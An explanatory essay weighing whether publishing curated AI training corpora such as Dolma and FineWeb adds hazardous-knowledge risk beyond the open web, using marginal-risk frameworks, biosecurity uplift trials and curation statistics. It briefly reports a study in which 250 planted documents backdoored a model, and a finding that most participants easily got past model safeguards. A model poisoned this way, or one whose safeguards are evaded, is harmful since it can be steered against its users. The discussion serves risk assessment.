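# Whether publishing curated AI training corpora makes hazardous knowledge easier to obtain than the open web does

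## Open training corpora and the dispute over publishing them

A training corpus is the text from which a language model learns. A model gains most of its general knowledge in pretraining, when developers train it to predict each next token in the corpus. A token is a word or a piece of one. Modern corpora hold trillions of tokens, and developers take most of that text from the public internet, as Kandpal, Lester and colleagues explain in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025).

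Most AI developers keep their training corpora private, but a few publish them for anyone to download. People disagree about whether this makes it easier to obtain hazardous knowledge, meaning technical information that could materially help someone cause serious harm, especially by biological, chemical or cyber means. Some argue that publishing another copy changes nothing because the text was already on the web. Others argue that a cleaned and sorted collection is more useful to a malicious person than the scattered pages were.

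### From web page to corpus

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 for researchers who could not crawl the web themselves. Its crawler, CCBot, downloads and stores web pages. Because it cannot fetch everything, Common Crawl prioritizes sites by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the well-linked center of the web. About once a month it releases a new crawl, free to download. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. That crawl's extracted plain text compresses to less than 6 TiB, which fits on a single large hard drive. Common Crawl says its whole archive holds over 300 billion pages.

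A crawl in this state is poor training material. The Mozilla Foundation points out that Common Crawl's main purpose was never to supply AI developers, who have to filter its data before training on it. To make a curated corpus, developers extract the readable text, remove repeated pages (deduplication) and apply rules or classifiers that keep the pages most useful for training (quality filters). *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), by the Common Crawl researchers Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, lists C4, The Pile, RefinedWeb, Dolma and FineWeb among the corpora derived from Common Crawl. According to Common Crawl, filtered pages from its archive also supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3.

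Some corpora contain more than web pages. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published Dolma 3 with its Olmo 3 models in November 2025. The corpus has about 9.3 trillion tokens and includes scientific PDFs, code and mathematics problems (Willison, *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, 2025). The Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, draws on 30 sources, including research papers, patents and medical articles.

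### Why some projects publish

Olmo 3 is a fully open model: Ai2 released the training data and code along with the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Without the data, nobody outside Ai2 could repeat the training run, or change one part of it and measure the effect. Kandpal and colleagues list other research that depends on open corpora, including work on memorisation, where a model reproduces passages of its training text. Memorisation is much easier to show when researchers have that text to compare with the model's output.

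Another argument for publishing corpora is security, since outsiders can look for planted documents only in a corpus they can read. Willison cites an Anthropic experiment in which 250 such documents were enough to put a backdoor into a large model, so that a certain short prompt set off unwanted behaviour. Outsiders also need to read the corpus to check for contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data and inflated a model's scores. The tools for inspecting corpora are still rough. When Willison asked Olmo 3 for a biography of himself, Ai2's own tracing tool matched the answer to stray phrases in documents that had nothing to do with him.

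Open data also lets outsiders check what a filter has done. In an early example, *What's in the Box?* (2021), Luccioni and Viviano took a random 1% of one crawl, about 5.8 million pages after language filtering. They scored each page with a common quality filter of the time, which rates text by how closely it resembles a reference source such as Wikipedia. Sexual content was less common in the best-rated third, where 0.42% of pages contained three or more terms from a list of sexual vocabulary, compared with 1.36% of all pages. Hate speech was not, with one detector flagging 5.77% of the best-rated third and 5.24% of the whole sample.

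Hazard filtering removes documents on dangerous topics from a training corpus so that a model does not learn about them. A developer may announce that it has filtered its corpus, but outsiders can't confirm this unless they can search what remains. The same search would also find any dangerous documents the filter missed. Much of the case for publishing corpora and much of the worry about it rest on this ability to search them.

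### The already-public claim

Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta, writes in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that its crawler, CCBot, collects publicly accessible pages, does not log in to any site and follows the instructions that site owners leave for crawlers. Skrenta was blunter with Reisner, whose Atlantic article, *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (2025), quotes him as telling publishers that they shouldn't have put their content on the internet if they didn't want it there. Common Crawl has also endorsed a principle from the copyright debate that "the 'right to read' should encompass the 'right to mine'", meaning that people who may read a page should also be allowed to analyse it by machine.

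Applied to hazardous knowledge, the argument is that publishing a corpus filtered from Common Crawl makes no new documents available. The corpus is a subset of an archive that anyone can download, and the archive holds only what servers once sent to anonymous visitors. On this view, withholding the corpus would leave every dangerous page where it was, and a competent team could rebuild something similar from the same crawls. A person who wants one particular document would also do better to use a search engine than to look through trillions of tokens.

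Most of this is right, but it addresses only whether a text is public somewhere. Someone planning harm also has to find the text, recognise its worth and collect it without being noticed. The time, skill, money and risk of detection involved are the search cost, which can remain high even when a text is fully public.

### The aggregation claim

The opposing claim starts from the effort of searching. Aggregation means bringing scattered items together so that the collection reveals or enables more than the items do separately. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the types of hazard that the paper catalogues apply to a corpus.

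An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to especially potent ideas or data, even ones already in the open literature. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a vast search task, and pointing to a promising area shortens it. He calls it a mistake to suppose that further discussion of an idea can do no harm once the idea is public. An information-burying hazard is the harm that irrelevant material does by making relevant material harder to find. Bostrom had honest searchers in mind, but irrelevant material hinders malicious ones too. The advertising and chatter around a dangerous page on the raw web give a little protection, and a quality filter removes some of it. An information infrastructure misuse hazard is the risk that a system will serve a harmful purpose while working exactly as its builders intended, as when someone misuses a public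 dataset without having to break into it.

The strongest version of the aggregation claim grants that every document was public. It holds that the work of finding, sorting and connecting the documents kept most people from using them, and that curators now do much of this work and give away the result. A person doesn't even have to read the text, since a model can learn from it.

Bostrom's paper shows that the material being already public doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows little more. Bostrom set out to catalogue possible harms and expressly declined to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He also thought that "in many cases, the best response is no response". The attention hazard in particular applies only loosely to a corpus, because several trillion tokens of mixed text don't direct readers to dangerous material the way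 a web page headed "the ten most dangerous papers" would, unless somebody adds an index or a label.

Both claims can be true, because one is about which texts people can reach and the other is about how much effort it takes to reach them. The disagreement is therefore over how much effort a given corpus saves, and for whom.

### Three meanings of "the open web"

Judging whether a corpus adds something to the open web requires a baseline of what a person could already do without the corpus. People use "the open web" to mean at least three different baselines.

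The most literal definition of the open web is the set of pages that load in a browser today, and pages disappear from it all the time. For Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears*, researchers sampled pages from each year between 2013 and 2023 and tried to open them. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were gone a decade later. The losses were a quarter for the whole period and 8% for pages from 2023 (*Pew Research on Link Rot*, 2024). The samples came from Common Crawl, so its crawler, CCBot, had once reached every page that failed to open. A corpus made from old crawls therefore adds text to what live pages offer, but how much information it adds is less clear. The text from a dead address may still exist elsewhere, and some addresses that still load now show something different.

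Paywalls complicate this baseline further. Reisner, quoted in *A Profile of Common Crawl*, explains that many news sites send the full article first and then run code that hides it from non-subscribers. CCBot never runs that code, so it stores the whole article. Skrenta replies that Common Crawl does not go "behind paywalls". Both accounts can be accurate, and a crawler can receive text that an ordinary reader cannot see. More owners are also shutting crawlers out. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026), Macpherson and Tumadóttir describe a measurable fall in the openness of online information and say the most valuable content is the most likely to be closed off. So old crawls keep pages that their owners have since closed, while new crawls miss pages that people can still read.

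For most people, though, the open web is what a search engine shows them. A page can be online and still be very hard to find because few sites link to it or because it ranks on the fortieth page of results. A corpus that someone can search in full might expose such pages. The gain is probably smaller than this suggests, because Common Crawl also favours well-linked sites and so is likely to include few of the obscure pages that are hard to find through a search engine.

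The widest baseline is the web together with its archives. A corpus filtered from Common Crawl adds no text to that baseline and can contribute only selection and arrangement. Archived text is also hard to withdraw. Skrenta writes that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it hides the affected pages from its public indexes and leaves them out of later crawls. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that publishers who asked for deletion were told that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. In June 2026 a trade body for US publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter in which it questioned whether removals happen at all, as Tobitt reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026). Still, the archive is far from complete, and a corpus filtered from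 it cannot include pages that CCBot never fetched. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano model each crawl as a partial sample, with a stable core of sites that return every time and a short-lived remainder.

Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to the baseline, can be large or close to zero for the same page, depending on whether the baseline includes web archives. For example, a corpus might contain a technical page that someone posted in 2014, that Common Crawl captured, and that the owner deleted in 2018. The corpus makes a lost text available again if the baseline is live pages or search results, but it just saves a skilled person some work if the baseline also includes archives.

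The fair reading depends on the date and on who one is worried about. In 2021 Luccioni and Viviano judged that analysing all of Common Crawl took computing power far beyond most research institutions, so it would have been odd to assume that a lone amateur had access to it. That has changed for some purposes. According to the web page *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, anyone can now use a laptop to query the index of a crawl of more than two billion pages. The index lists addresses, languages and file types, with pointers to the stored pages, but does not include the pages' text. As such tools improve, the archive becomes a realistic baseline for more people, and a curated corpus adds less to it.

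### What a corpus might add

Five possible additions are specific enough to check against actual corpora.

1. Deleted pages survive. The archive already preserves them, but each downloaded corpus is one more copy, beyond the reach of the page's owner and of Common Crawl.

2. Technical text makes up a larger share. Ai2 cut Dolma 3 down to a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens with more code and mathematics than its earlier corpora had. Scientific PDFs may matter more, because Common Crawl cut off every file at 1 MiB until March 2025 and at 5 MiB since, and a long scanned report easily exceeds either limit.

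3. Labels sort the text by topic or quality. They come closest to Bostrom's attention hazard, though a broad label still leaves an enormous pile to search. Curated corpora have no monopoly on them: Common Crawl has added IBM's GneissWeb annotations to its own data, which mark pages by quality and by categories such as medicine, education and technology.

4. Bulk search becomes private. Someone who has downloaded a corpus can run thousands of queries over its full text on their own machine, and no search company keeps a record or refuses a result.

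5. The text can train models. This is what curators made it for, and it works: Kandpal and colleagues trained two models of 7 billion parameters on the Common Pile that compete with Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size. A person could in principle use such a corpus to teach a model what its developer had filtered out. The harm would then come from what the model can explain or do, even if nobody had ever looked up a single document in the corpus.

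## The marginal-risk test, applied to a dataset instead of a model

The usual method for deciding whether a release adds danger comes from a debate over open-weight models. Critics pointed out that these models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and defenders replied that the same information was on the internet. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argued that researchers in this debate were assessing different parts of the problem, and proposed a six-step framework for working out the marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged in this way.

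Kapoor and colleagues wrote about model weights. Their definition of an open model doesn't require public training data, and they mention such data mainly as a help to science. But they based their marginal-risk framework on threat modelling in computer security, where analysts work out what a particular attacker could do with a particular tool, so it applies to a corpus with little change.

### The six steps

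The analyst starts by specifying the kind of misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources. "Terrorists could download Dolma" is too vague to count as a threat. Specific threats include a lone amateur searching the text for instructions, a trained chemist looking for one missing detail, and a group training a model on the text. The amateur needs several terabytes of storage and a way to search the text. The group needs a lot of computing power. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. A state weapons programme could process Common Crawl itself, so a curated corpus would save it some engineering work at most.

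The analyst next assesses the existing risk, meaning the harm that could happen without the release. For weights, the analyst has to check whether the model's answers are available elsewhere. Web text in a corpus was, almost by definition, public at some time, so the analyst mainly has to decide whether the baseline for this attacker is live pages, search results or the archive.

The third item is existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of email filters, which catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Some defences against hazardous knowledge act on the text itself, as when a site owner takes a page down or a search engine drops a result. A downloaded corpus bypasses these defences, but it doesn't help get a suspicious order past a DNA manufacturer that screens its customers' requests. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not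 be a major barrier to biological attacks, and that stronger interventions may be possible at later stages.

The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only after that. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, since they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at it with open models, and attackers already had good tools for it. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users can fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, people with no particular skill can then use the result, and there were already victims. A corpus of public text looks more like the software case, since it mostly duplicates what already exists. It would look more like the image case if somebody showed that it let unskilled people do things they couldn't do before.

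The risk of publishing a corpus can be compared with the risk of a restricted release, not only with that of no release. Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines, such as offering a model only through a company's servers. The equivalent for a corpus would be to give it only to vetted researchers, or to let outsiders search it through a website that logs queries. The search website would be enough for many contamination checks, but not for repeating a training run.

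The fifth step is to ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. A curator can remove a dangerous document from the next version but can't delete copies people already have of the old one. Publication also helps defenders, because anyone who builds a hazard filter can test it on the text that developers use.

Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. For a corpus, the difficult uncertainty is how the risk will change after release. The text stays the same, but people can do more with it as search tools improve and training gets cheaper, so an assessment from the day of publication goes out of date.

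Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse analyses against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They added that the gaps left the analyses insufficient to show an increased risk from open models, but didn't make them wrong. Even a complete analysis wouldn't settle whether to publish, because the framework can't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

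### What weights can do and text can't

According to Kapoor and colleagues, five properties set open models apart from closed ones: more people get access, users can customise the model, they can run it on their own machines, the developer can't withdraw it, and the developer can't monitor its use. A published corpus has all five. People can cut it down to the part they want, search it unobserved on their own machines, and keep their copy after the curator withdraws it. If these properties alone made a release dangerous, a corpus would be as dangerous as a model.

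A model can explain a paper to a beginner, adapt a method to the equipment at hand and suggest why an attempt failed. Someone searching a corpus gets only documents, each written for its author's intended readers. They have to know the right search terms, judge which results are correct and work out what the documents leave out.

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic had over a dozen experts test whether its model Claude Mythos Preview could help with biological threats. They reported that it could compress weeks of reading across disciplines into a single session, and several independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. A corpus of papers, by contrast, is probably most useful to people who already know a good deal, so it may be least useful to the amateurs who feature in most discussions of hazardous knowledge.

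A corpus has two advantages over a model: its users never face a refusal, and they get an author's exact words, where a model may make something up. Avoiding refusals matters little, at least for the models tested in 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that 89.6% of the participants who used language models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Exact wording matters more, because models' mistakes have caused people serious problems in the laboratory.

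Someone could also train a model on the corpus. That model should be compared with the open-weight models anyone can already download, which are far better than anything an amateur could train from scratch. Training on the corpus therefore adds little risk, except where a developer has filtered a subject out of a model and someone uses public text to put it back.

### Uplift, and where the effort goes

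For a given person and a given task, the uplift from a corpus is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the web and the corpus) − P(success with the web alone)

The second term is the baseline, which people tend to leave out. Knowing that a corpus contains a dangerous document doesn't help us estimate either term.

We can guess at the size of the difference by splitting an attacker's effort into finding the text, understanding it, obtaining materials and equipment, and doing the work. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours with the web alone and a corpus halves the time spent finding the text. All the numbers in this table are invented.

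| Stage | Hours with the web alone | Hours with the web and the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 5 | 2.5 |
| Understanding | 25 | 25 |
| Obtaining | 20 | 20 |
| Doing | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 97.5 |

The corpus saves 2.5% of the effort by halving the search. A perfect index that took the person straight to the right page would save 5%, the most that any improvement in finding could save. These figures depend almost entirely on the assumed split between finding and doing. For somebody who wants a leaked password, finding might take 60 hours out of 100 and doing almost none, so halving the search would save 30%.

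The formula uses probabilities rather than hours, so suppose the attacker has to get through all four stages, with invented chances of 90% for finding, 30% for understanding, 40% for obtaining and 10% for doing. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 1.08%. If the corpus makes finding certain, the overall chance rises to 1.2%, an uplift of 0.12 percentage points. Now suppose the crucial document is obscure, so that the chance of finding it is only 10% on the web but 80% with the corpus. The overall chance then rises eightfold, from 0.12% to 0.96%, though it is still below 1%.

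A corpus matters most when a document is necessary and hard to find, and hardly at all when a few searches would turn it up. If the corpus only makes documents easier to find, the difficulty of the other stages doesn't affect the ratio between the chances of success with and without it, but it does keep the absolute gain small. Anyone quoting an uplift figure should say whether it's a ratio or a difference, since a rise from 0.12% to 0.96% is both an eightfold increase and a gain of 0.84 percentage points.

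The example is crude in at least two ways. The stages overlap, because a clearer document also shortens the time spent understanding it. And an hour of searching may carry more risk of detection than an hour of reading, so private search could help an attacker beyond the hours it saves.

### Trials with a web-only group

Several research teams have measured uplift by comparing people who had a language model and the web with people who had only the web. None of the teams gave participants a corpus, but their web-only groups are still useful here because they show how far people get with public text alone.

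The first trials, published in early 2024, tested models that are now long outdated. OpenAI compared 100 participants who planned biological threats with or without GPT-4, and found at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy over internet access, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts rated the two sets of plans about equally viable (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

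Anthropic later ran its own planning trials, using the internet as the comparison because it was the most easily accessible alternative to a model. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and one group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The groups had only 8 to 10 members each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

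Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to language models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5. The web-only group did badly even with plenty of time. On a test of practical virology knowledge, it scored 0.051, compared with 0.277 for novices with models and 0.222 for experts without them.

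The largest trial in a real laboratory gave a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They gave participants objectives but no protocols, so everybody had to find out how to do the work. The web-only group could use search engines, databases, online textbooks and videos, and could read discussion forums but not post.

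Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the web (6.6%). People with models did better on most of the individual tasks, and a pooled estimate made after the fact was a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but only weak evidence against a modest one.

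Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, recruited far more people but assessed only written plans. Their 527 participants had some basic technical education and planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios. Some had an unreleased model from the start, others had only a search engine, and a third group planned with the search engine and then revised the plan with the model. Expert graders didn't know which plans had involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, reached at least 10% of the scoring range, and appeared in both new and revised plans. They found material uplift only in the radiological domain. Amazon then added safeguards for that domain, and the model stayed below the threshold in a retest.

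Trained people are the least studied group. In 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a protocol for a demanding virology task within 16 hours. The 12 who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, significantly fewer than the web-only group, but that group had only six people. Nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol.

No published trial appears to have compared the web alone with the web plus a searchable corpus. Such a trial could use harmless tasks that depend on equally obscure documents, but it would need many participants. Distinguishing a 6.6% success rate from an 8.6% one takes about 2,700 people per group, by the standard sample-size formula with an 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% significance level. The gain in the 100-hour example is far smaller than that two-point difference. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9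 million for 153 people, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, so nobody is likely to measure the average uplift from a corpus directly.

### Whether finding text is the bottleneck

Most of this evidence suggests that finding text isn't what stops people. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 71 of the 76 people in the web-only group failed to complete the core tasks, although they had eight weeks and practically the whole web. They still found enough to learn some skills, and 55.3% succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model, and a text corpus contains no videos.

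*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyzes the same trial using the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the group with language models. In one task, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set whose sequences they already had. Of the 60 who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and 4 more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The models had often given bad advice. Hands-on skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than the original results suggested. The other obstacle was understanding, since participants misread the information in front of them.

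Gupta and colleagues' chemical results support the same conclusion. Experts rated the model's instruction as at least as good as a specialist teacher's in 69% of the cases they reviewed, yet the plans showed no material uplift over a search engine. If instruction of that quality, written in answer to the person's own questions, helped so little, a folder of papers seems unlikely to help more.

One odd result from Zhang and colleagues counts against this. Novices with language models outscored the web-only group on seven of eight problem sets. On the eighth, a long virology task, the researchers had given everyone the key published paper, and the groups scored about the same (0.582 with the web alone and 0.534 with models). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of the models' help on the other sets came from finding the right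 source, and a corpus that made such papers easier to find could provide some of the same help.

Of all the trials, this one comes closest to testing the aggregation claim, but the test is weak. No group did the task without the paper, so nobody knows how much the paper helped. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer. Zhang and colleagues report that 35% of participants named explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help and 25% named finding information, but their own analysis of the answers suggests that correcting major errors may have mattered more than either.

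Another reason not to dismiss finding altogether is that laboratory trials use standard techniques, which are well documented in public and easy to find. The trials provide little evidence about documents that are rare, deleted or buried, which is where the worked example gave an eightfold increase. They also don't cover cyber harms, where the text may itself be a password or a working program and there's little left to do after finding it. A corpus probably adds very little for a novice doing biological work that the public literature covers well, but the trials leave the question open for rare documents and for text that is usable as it stands.

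### Small additions and a moving baseline

One objection to marginal-risk reasoning is that it allows any number of small increases in risk without anyone adding them up. Each curator compares a new corpus with what is already available, including earlier corpora, finds a negligible difference and publishes.

The worked example gives part of the answer. If twenty successive releases each cut the remaining time for finding by 5%, the first saves a quarter of an hour, and all twenty reduce finding from 5 hours to about 1.8. That is a large cut in finding time, but it saves only 3.2 of the original 100 hours. Releases that speed up only this stage can't save more than the 5 hours it took. Real corpora also overlap heavily because many start from Common Crawl, so the twentieth would add much less than the first.

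The objection is stronger when the additions affect different stages. A corpus might make information faster to find, a model might make it faster to understand, and a laboratory service might do some of the practical work. Each provider could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the whole attack became much easier. One remedy is to measure against a fixed date as well. Anthropic does this for its models, judging uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. A fixed baseline shows the trend but is a poor guide to a single release, because it attributes to the newest product risk that would remain if the developer withheld it. A curator deciding whether to publish therefore needs the current baseline, while a government deciding whether suppliers should check their customers more carefully needs the fixed one.

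The current baseline has its own problem because it now includes AI assistants that search the web. Researchers already have to create web-only groups artificially. Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block the AI summaries that appear above search results, while Zhang and colleagues had participants switch to a results page without them.

For a corpus, this shift mostly lowers the marginal risk, because an assistant that finds, reads and explains a page does everything a search through a corpus does and more. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the general point that a model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already inexpensive and easy to get elsewhere. Critics will call this circular, since developers can excuse each release by pointing to the last. That objection applies better to models, where the developers being compared have often raised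 the baseline themselves, than to corpora. A corpus curator didn't create the search assistants, and withholding the corpus wouldn't remove them.

But better assistants could also make a corpus more useful. Somebody could run an open-weight model at home and have it search a downloaded corpus, which would combine the model's explanations with exact source text and leave no record with any company. The corpus's marginal risk would then rise as models improved. The gain over a model that already learned a good deal in training and can search the live web is unknown, but it is likely to be small for well-covered subjects and larger for documents that are no longer on the web.

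A higher chance of success also does not produce a proportional rise in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered the possibility that a future repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial would find a fivefold uplift from language models. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Most people who could do harm never try, and those who do try can fail or be caught for reasons unrelated to what they read.

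The developer of a closed model can tolerate some of this uncertainty. METR proposes running large human trials about twice a year and tightening a model's safeguards if the results are bad, and notes that this works only for releases that developers can reverse. Publishing a corpus can't be reversed, so its curators have to judge the risk beforehand, against a baseline that will keep changing. Because the average effect is likely to be too small for a trial to detect, they would do better to look for the few documents that are both usable and hard to find elsewhere. They can do this without a human trial by checking what information is already on public pages.

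## Dolma and FineWeb: what curation does to web text

A corpus can make a rare document easier to find only if the document survives curation. Ai2's Dolma, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens first released in August 2023, is useful for checking this because its curators published how much text each curation step affected. According to *Dolma*, the data sheet for that first version by Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues, about 2.4 trillion tokens came from 24 Common Crawl captures dating from 2020 to 2023. The rest came from C4 (an older filtered crawl), academic papers, code, out-of-copyright books and Wikipedia.

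### One page's route through Dolma

A web page about repairing a water pump might have a menu, a photograph, a table of parts, a few paragraphs of instructions and readers' comments. Common Crawl might have captured it three times.

Ai2's software first extracts plain text from the page's HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display it. This removes the photograph and would remove any diagram. The software also deletes paragraphs that recur across many pages, including the menu. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in a longer paper also titled *Dolma*, put these at about 70% of all paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation.

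The next step removes duplicates by URL, so only one of the three captures stays, because they share a web address. It removed 53.2% of documents, according to the longer paper. The data sheet's description, "53% of duplicates removed", is loosely worded. A language filter drops pages that are unlikely to be in English, which rules out more than half of Common Crawl, so a dangerous page in Russian or Chinese would rarely reach Dolma.

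The quality rules damage the pump page most. One rule, borrowed from C4, deletes every line that doesn't end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark, and it tagged 22.73% of the data for removal. It deletes headings and nearly every row of a parts table. A second set of rules, which DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model to catch unnatural text, tagged 15.23%.

A classifier then scores each sentence for toxicity and removes those above a cut-off. Ai2 trained it on a public collection of toxic and ordinary online comments. This step tagged only 1.01% of the data. It might delete an insult from the comments under the pump page, but it would keep the instructions.

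The 2024 version of Dolma used two classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content, which removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues also tried a much stricter cut-off, which removed about a third of the text and produced better models, but they chose the more permissive one because the strict one would have left too few tokens to meet their target.

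Another filter masks email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and drops any page that contains six or more of them. The pipeline then removes paragraphs that it has already processed on other pages. This step tagged 19.01% of the data. If the pump page copied its safety warning from the manufacturer's site, the warning may remain only in the manufacturer's document. A last check removes the passages, 0.003% of the corpus, that also occur in Ai2's test sets.

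After curation, the pump page is a few paragraphs of clean prose. That suits a language model or a reader who wants the general idea. Someone trying to do the repair might lose more from the missing table than they gain from the cleaner text, since quantities, part numbers and drawings often contain what the prose leaves out. Curation presumably affects hazardous technical text the same way, removing some of the useful detail along with the surrounding clutter.

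The lost detail can be recovered, however, because every web document in Dolma keeps its URL as its identifier. Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues explain that users can match these identifiers to Common Crawl's files to get the original HTML. Someone who finds a promising passage in Dolma can use its URL to find the complete page, live or archived.

### What FineWeb and Dolma 3 do now

FineWeb comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl captures, about five times the size of the first Dolma. The curation steps are similar to Dolma's, starting with a blocklist of unwanted URLs and ending with the masking of email and IP addresses. According to the *FineWeb Datasheet*, each document comes with its URL, its crawl date and the location of the archive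 file that holds the original.

Unlike Dolma, FineWeb removes near-copies within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that Common Crawl visited in five different years can appear five times. Its curators tested keeping only one document per URL, but this removed 71.5% of the tokens, and models trained on the smaller version did worse.

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb. Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 model rate sample pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching, trained a classifier on the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report, this left 1.3 trillion tokens, and a looser version has 5.4 trillion. Hugging Face instructed the model to look for material suited to primary and grade school and to reserve the top marks for pages without advanced concepts, so a specialist's laboratory notes would probably score badly.

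Even so, the selection moves the corpus towards science. The share of text about health, medicine and biology is 1.8 percentage points higher in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, while the shares for business, entertainment and travel are lower. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu also predicts academic papers better than one trained on FineWeb, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 10.2 instead of 12.2. It predicts ordinary web pages worse, with a perplexity of 18.3 instead of 14.5.

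Ai2 has also moved toward filtering web text with trained models. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues had deliberately used fixed rules instead of filters in which a trained model judges each page. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how, for the later OLMo 2 models, Ai2 used web text that another group had selected with a classifier, keeping only the top 10% by quality. With Dolma 3, Ai2 ranks the whole web collection.

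*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's paper on the models, reports that Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl captures, up to the end of 2024. A blocklist for spam and adult sites and rules on length, symbols, repetition and language reduced these to 38.8 billion. Two thirds of those were exact copies of other documents. After Ai2 removed these, along with near-copies and repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents were left, or about one in 26 of the original number.

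Ai2 then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology, and divided each topic into 20 bands by quality score. The quality classifier was trained on examples of good answers and explanations, so it gives higher scores to text that explains things. To make the final training mix, Ai2 gave more weight to science, mathematics and software, discarded the lower bands, and repeated the best pages up to seven times. The mix draws on 3.15 billion different web pages, about one in 80 of those Ai2 started with.

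Ai2's sorted collection, *Dolma 3 Pool*, is also public. Its web text is divided into folders named by topic and quality band, and users can read from one folder without downloading the rest. But the 480 folders hold 9.7 billion pages, an average of about 20 million each, so the labels do little to narrow a search.

The academic PDFs in Dolma 3 may matter more. Ai2 gathered them with its own crawler rather than taking them from Common Crawl. The crawler concentrated on academic sites and paper repositories, followed site owners' instructions and did not bypass paywalls. Ai2 collected 238 million PDFs and converted them to plain text with its own software, and about 101 million remained after filtering. These average about 9,600 tokens each, more than eleven times as many as the average web page in the pool.

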